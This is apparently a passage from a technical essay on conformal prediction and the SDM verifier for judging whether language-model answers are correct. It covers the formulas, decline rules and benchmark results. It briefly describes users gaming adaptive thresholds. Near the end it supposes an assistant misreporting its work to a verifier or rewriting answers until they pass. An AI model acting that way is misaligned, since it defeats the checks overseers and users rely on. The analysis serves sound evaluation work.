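αₜ₊₁ − α₁ = γ(Tα − number of misses), with t = T.

The working rate can't drift far outside the range from 0 to 1. If it falls below 0, the set includes everything and can't miss, so the rate rises again. If it goes above 1, the set is empty and always misses, so the rate falls. The number of misses over T requests therefore stays close to Tα. Starting from α₁ = 0.1 with γ = 0.01, the average error rate is within 91/T of the target, which is 9.1 percentage points after 1,000 requests and 0.9 after 10,000.

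This argument can fail for sampled answers, because the right answer may not be among the samples, and then even a working rate below 0 doesn't stop the misses. It works for a filter that deletes doubtful claims, since the filter can return an empty answer.

The main requirement is prompt feedback. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but nobody checks most of a pharmacy assistant's answers. Users' complaints are a poor substitute, since people complain only about errors they notice. A developer could update the threshold after experts check each answer in a random sample. The long-run average would then apply to the checked answers and be an estimate for the rest.

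A long-run average also allows bad periods. When the first questions about the new drugs arrive, the system may get a dozen in a row wrong before its sets include everything. Like marginal coverage, the average can hide errors concentrated in one group.

### Changing models and hostile users

The table compares the three methods on changes that a general-purpose assistant is likely to meet.

| Change | Weighted conformal prediction | Less weight on old cases | Adaptive conformal inference |
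|---|---|---|---|
| More questions of a familiar kind | Works if the estimated weights are accurate | Helps if the change is gradual | Adjusts after errors |
| Questions of a kind never calibrated | No basis for a threshold | The guarantee drops by up to their share of requests | Errors continue until feedback arrives |
| New model version | Needs new scores, and often new labels | Needs new scores, and often new labels | Adjusts after errors |
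| Users looking for failures | Weights are unknown and keep changing | The loss can be as large as the whole guarantee | The average holds, but attackers can choose when errors occur |

A new model version causes little trouble for multiple-choice questions, because the developer can run the new model on the old questions and reuse the stored correct answers. In free text, the new model writes different answers, so the developer needs new labels, as in Chen and colleagues' tests of claim filters. A new search tool causes a similar problem, because the model may write a different answer after reading different pages.

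Hostile users can manipulate adaptive conformal inference. With γ = 0.01, a user can raise the working error rate from 0.1 to 0.2 by asking 100 easy questions. The next prediction set is then smaller, and the user can ask the question they want the system to get wrong. Another user could ask questions that the model always fails, until the system gives everyone huge sets or declines to answer. In both cases, the average error rate stays close to the target. Keeping a separate working rate for each user would limit the damage, but few users ask enough questions with checked answers for their own average to settle.

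### Deep k-nearest neighbors and exemplar auditing

A system can abstain on unfamiliar inputs instead of correcting its threshold for them. One way to recognize them is to measure how close each input is to labeled examples. kNN-LM uses the distance between hidden states to predict the next word, but the same distance can help show whether a finished prediction is reliable.

Papernot and McDaniel did this for image classifiers in 2018 with deep k-nearest neighbors. For a new image, the method finds the nearest training images in each layer of the network and counts how many have a label other than the predicted one. With 75 neighbors in each of four layers, the count is between 0 and 300. The prediction's credibility is the fraction of images in a calibration set that have a count at least as high. If only 1% do, the credibility is 0.01 and the system can decline to answer.

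This is a form of conformal prediction with a score based on neighbors, so its guarantee also requires exchangeability. The designers hoped it would also catch images altered to fool the network, but in 2019 Sitawarin and Wagner developed an attack on the neighbor search that was much more effective against the method than earlier attacks. An attacker who can work out which inputs land near trusted examples can try to produce such an input.

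*Detecting Local Insights from Global Labels* (Schmaltz, 2019) applied the same idea to text, using a method called exemplar auditing to find grammatical errors in sentences written by learners of English. A database stores a list of numbers for each word of the training text, along with the network's prediction for that word and any known label. When the network flags a word in a new sentence, a program finds the most similar stored word. The system accepts the flag only if the network had also flagged the stored word. A stricter rule also requires that the sentence containing the stored word actually had an error.

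The database makes corrections easy. Schmaltz added 50,000 correct sentences from news articles to it without retraining the network. The system could use these to reject false alarms on news text, which differs from learners' writing. As with a kNN-LM datastore, a person could look up the stored sentence behind a decision and mark it to be ignored.

*Exemplar Auditing for Multi-Label Biomedical Text Classification* (Schmaltz and Beam, 2020) extended the method to hospital discharge summaries, where a network assigns billing codes. For each code the network assigns, a program retrieves the nearest training example of four kinds: those where the network correctly assigned the code, wrongly assigned it, wrongly left it out, and correctly left it out. If the nearest of the four is a past mistake, a clinician has a reason to check the new prediction. Schmaltz and Beam found that the distances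 to these examples helped indicate whether a prediction was right.

### The SDM formula

Schmaltz now works at Reexpress AI, which develops a verifier based on this research. *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Universal Verification* (Schmaltz, 2025) introduced the method, called SDM. *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations*, a later paper from the same year, describes a simpler version.

The verifier can judge whether an assistant's answer is correct. A language model reads the question and the answer, and a small added network condenses its hidden states into a shorter list of numbers. The verifier then uses three quantities:

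- Similarity, q, is a count of matching training examples. Starting from the nearest example, the program counts how many in a row the verifier judged correctly and gave the same label as the new answer. The count stops at the first example that fails either test.
- Distance, d, is a number between 0 and 1 based on how far away the nearest training example is. It is the share of calibration cases that are even farther from their own nearest training example. The program computes this share separately for correct and incorrect answers and uses the lower of the two. A high d therefore means that the new answer is close to the training data.
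- Magnitude, z, is the network's score for a label, as in an ordinary classifier.

Ordinary softmax raises the constant e, about 2.718, to the power of each score and divides by the total. SDM replaces e with 2 + q and multiplies each score by d, so the probability of label i is

(2 + q)^(d zᵢ) / Σ (2 + q)^(d z_c),

where the sum runs over all labels c.

Suppose the scores are 2 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect". If q = 50 and d = 0.9, the term for "correct" is 52^1.8, or about 1,227, and the term for "incorrect" is 52⁰ = 1. The probability of "correct" is 1,227/1,228, or 0.999. The same scores can give very different results with other values of q and d.

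| q | d | Probability of "correct" |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.9 | 0.999 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.78 |
| Any | 0 | 0.50 |

Softmax would give 0.88 in every row because it uses only the scores. With SDM, when an answer is farther from the training data than every calibration case, d = 0 and the verifier gives both labels equal probability, whatever their scores.

The formula is a design choice and does not ensure that answers assigned a probability of 0.999 are correct 99.9% of the time, so the developer still has to use labeled cases to decide which judgments to accept.

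### Deciding when to decline

In the later paper, the developer finds the inputs that the verifier can judge reliably in three steps, here with a 95% target.

1. For each calibration case, compute q′, which is the smaller of q and (2 + q)^p, where p is the probability of the predicted label. This lowers the similarity when the verifier is less certain. For q = 50 and p = 0.9, q′ is about 35.
2. Look only at calibration cases whose q′ is at or above some limit. For each label, find the probability that 95% of the cases with that true label reach or exceed. Raise the limit on q′ until this probability is at least 0.95 for every label. These values become the labels' thresholds.
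3. Judge a new input only if its q′ reaches the limit and the probability of its predicted label reaches that label's threshold. Otherwise, decline.

The limit can be strict. For one model judging movie reviews, it was 52.2, so the verifier would decline an input with q = 50 even at a probability of 0.999. On a harder task, judging factual statements, the limit was 95.0. If no limit works, the verifier declines every input.

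A person can inspect the training examples behind q and their labels, and can add labeled examples later without retraining the network. Adding examples also changes q and d for other inputs, so the developer would then need to repeat the three steps.

### What is proved and what is measured

The proof covers familiar inputs. Suppose there are two labels and both thresholds are above 0.5. The two probabilities add up to one, so an answer can pass at most one threshold. Suppose also that the new answers that reach the limit on q′ are exchangeable with the calibration answers that reach it. Then about 95% or more of the correct new answers that reach the limit pass the threshold for "correct", so the verifier is right on average about at least 95% of the time among the correct answers it labels. The same holds for incorrect answers. This is conformal prediction with a separate threshold for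 each true label, which Vovk used for spam and legitimate mail.

Users don't know the true label, though. They see the verdict "correct" and want to know how often that verdict is right, which also depends on how often the assistant answers correctly. Suppose the verifier judges 1,000 answers and correctly classifies 95% of the correct ones and 95% of the incorrect ones. If 500 of the answers are correct, 95% of its "correct" verdicts are right. If only 200 are correct, it approves 190 of them along with 40 of the 800 incorrect ones, so only about 83% of its "correct" verdicts are right. Schmaltz presents reliability for each verdict as an experimental result.

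The way the verifier is built weakens the proof even for familiar inputs. Schmaltz uses the calibration set to decide when to stop training, to choose among ten trained networks, to compute d and to find the limit on q′. The standard proof requires the scoring rule to be fixed before anyone uses the calibration cases. The effect may be small with thousands of calibration cases, and an auditor could measure it with fresh cases. Schmaltz describes the procedure as estimating a region that approximately meets the assumptions.

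No theorem covers new kinds of input. The verifier always declines when d = 0, but the network determines which inputs are far away. A question about a new drug may look almost identical to hundreds of questions about older drugs that the assistant answered correctly. The network could place it among them, which would give it a high q and a high d. Schmaltz acknowledges that no method can stay calibrated under every possible shift, and that handling changes in the right answers requires outside information.

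### Tests on unfamiliar inputs

The later paper mostly tested SDM on text classification, with the labels "positive" and "negative" or "true" and "false". Schmaltz trained and calibrated one version on 18,000 movie reviews and another on 6,000 factual statements made from templates. The test inputs included social media posts, and factual statements that a language model had written.

The table shows results for Phi-3.5, an open Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters. It compares SDM with APS, an existing conformal method. APS counted as judging an input when its prediction set held a single label. The target for both methods was 95% accuracy on the inputs they judged.

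| Test inputs | Judged by APS | Accuracy of APS | Judged by SDM | Accuracy of SDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 90% | 98% | 68% | 99% |
| Social media posts | 32% | 68% | 1% | 100% |
| Factual statements | 52% | 79% | 12% | 100% |
| Movie reviews with their words shuffled | 47% | 91% | Under 1% | 100% |

SDM avoided the large drop in accuracy, but only by declining nearly all unfamiliar inputs. Its underlying network classified 88% of the social media posts correctly, so most of the judgments SDM withheld would have been right. With Mixtral 8x7B, a larger open model, SDM couldn't find a workable limit for the factual statements and declined all 245 of them.

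The perfect scores are also weak evidence because they rest on few cases. SDM classified only about 29 of the factual statements. Even if its underlying error rate were 10%, it would get all 29 right about 5% of the time. All 29 statements were true, so the test doesn't show whether SDM can reliably identify false ones.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to APS, since conformal prediction guarantees coverage over all inputs, not separately for sets with one label. Schmaltz didn't compare SDM with weighted or adaptive conformal prediction. A Bayesian method did better than APS in one of the tests. With Mixtral, it classified about 12% of the social media posts with 96% accuracy, while SDM classified about 2% with 95% accuracy. But only 79% of the Bayesian method's "negative" classifications were right.

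The similarity count mainly helped the verifier accept more of the familiar inputs. Without it, the formula still declined over 99% of the posts, so distance alone was enough to reject them, but the formula accepted only 54% of the ordinary movie reviews, compared with 68% for the full method.

The strongest evidence comes from a test of GPT-4o in the earlier paper, which used a different version of the method. The verifier's input was only seven numbers for each multiple-choice answer, based on the output token probabilities and GPT-4o's stated confidence. It trained on about 102,000 questions, mostly from the MMLU benchmark and its practice material, and the test included 5,413 questions from the harder MMLU-Pro.

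| Questions | Method | Share judged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | GPT-4o's stated confidence at least 95% | 35% | 95.3% |
| MMLU | SDM | 38% | 95.7% |
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o's stated confidence at least 95% | 16% | 85.7% |
| MMLU-Pro | SDM | 22% | 95.8% |

SDM's accuracy is based on about 1,190 of the MMLU-Pro questions, so its standard error is only about 0.6 percentage points. But the shift was fairly mild, from four-option exam questions to harder ones in the same format.

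The test also uncovered mistakes in the benchmark. On the computer science questions, SDM accepted five answers that differed from the answer key. Schmaltz checked them and found that the key was wrong for four and that the fifth question was arguably ambiguous. An auditor could use the verifier in the same way to find bad labels in a calibration set.

### A tool for assistants and agents

*Introspectable, Updatable, and Uncertainty-aware Classification of Language Model Instruction-following* (Schmaltz, May 2026) presents an open-source tool that an assistant can call to check whether an answer follows the user's instructions. The tool works with closed models, so an outsider doesn't need their weights.

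In Reexpress AI's *OpenVerification1 Eval*, version 2.1.0 of the tool judged 69% of 5,000 test items that the company had held out from training, and was correct on about 98% of those. On 5,346 items based on GPT-4o's answers to MMLU-Pro questions, it judged 54% with 95% accuracy. If it had judged all of them, it would have been correct on about 88%.

These figures measure the verifier by itself. The evaluation gave it each question and answer directly from the benchmark, whereas in use an assistant decides when to call the verifier and what to send. The assistant could summarize its work too favorably, leave out a failed step or skip the check. It could also keep rewriting an answer until the verifier accepts it. Each attempt is another chance for a wrong answer to pass, and answers selected this way are no longer exchangeable with the calibration cases. Measuring these effects would require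 running complete assistants and having people judge the final results.

All of these results come from Schmaltz or Reexpress AI, which has a commercial interest in the method. Schmaltz has published code to repeat the experiments, so outsiders can check the reported numbers. A better check would be for an independent group to test the method on unfamiliar requests that it collected itself, along with their correct answers.

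### Reducing an answer to "correct" or "incorrect"

SDM can handle free text because it needs only past answers with labels, not a list of possible answers. Schmaltz argues that a single verdict is usually enough, because a system either accepts an output or takes another step, such as searching for more information or splitting the task into smaller ones.

This works well for a short factual answer. In a long report, a verdict of "incorrect" doesn't show which statement is wrong or how serious the mistake is, since a misspelled name and a dangerous dose get the same label. If the labelers tolerate small mistakes, "correct" can mean only that an answer is mostly right. The labeling rules therefore determine what the guarantee covers, so an auditor needs to see them as well as the labels.

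The condensed representation can lose details too. In one experiment, the verifier's input combined the average hidden state across the text with the hidden state at the end of the text. One wrong digit in a thousand-word answer may barely change either, so the answer's representation could be close to those of correct answers.

In that experiment, a language model wrote its classifications of reviews, posts and factual statements in a fixed format, and the verifier judged whether they were correct. After fine-tuning, the model classified 89.6% of the social media posts correctly, but the verifier accepted fewer than 1% of its answers. Schmaltz didn't test open-ended writing such as essays, plans or research reports.

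The nearest examples can help a person understand the verifier's verdict, but they aren't evidence that the answer is correct. Suppose an assistant says that a patient can take a new painkiller with warfarin, and the verifier approves the answer because it correctly approved 60 similar answers about other drugs. A pharmacist could read all 60 without learning anything about the new painkiller.
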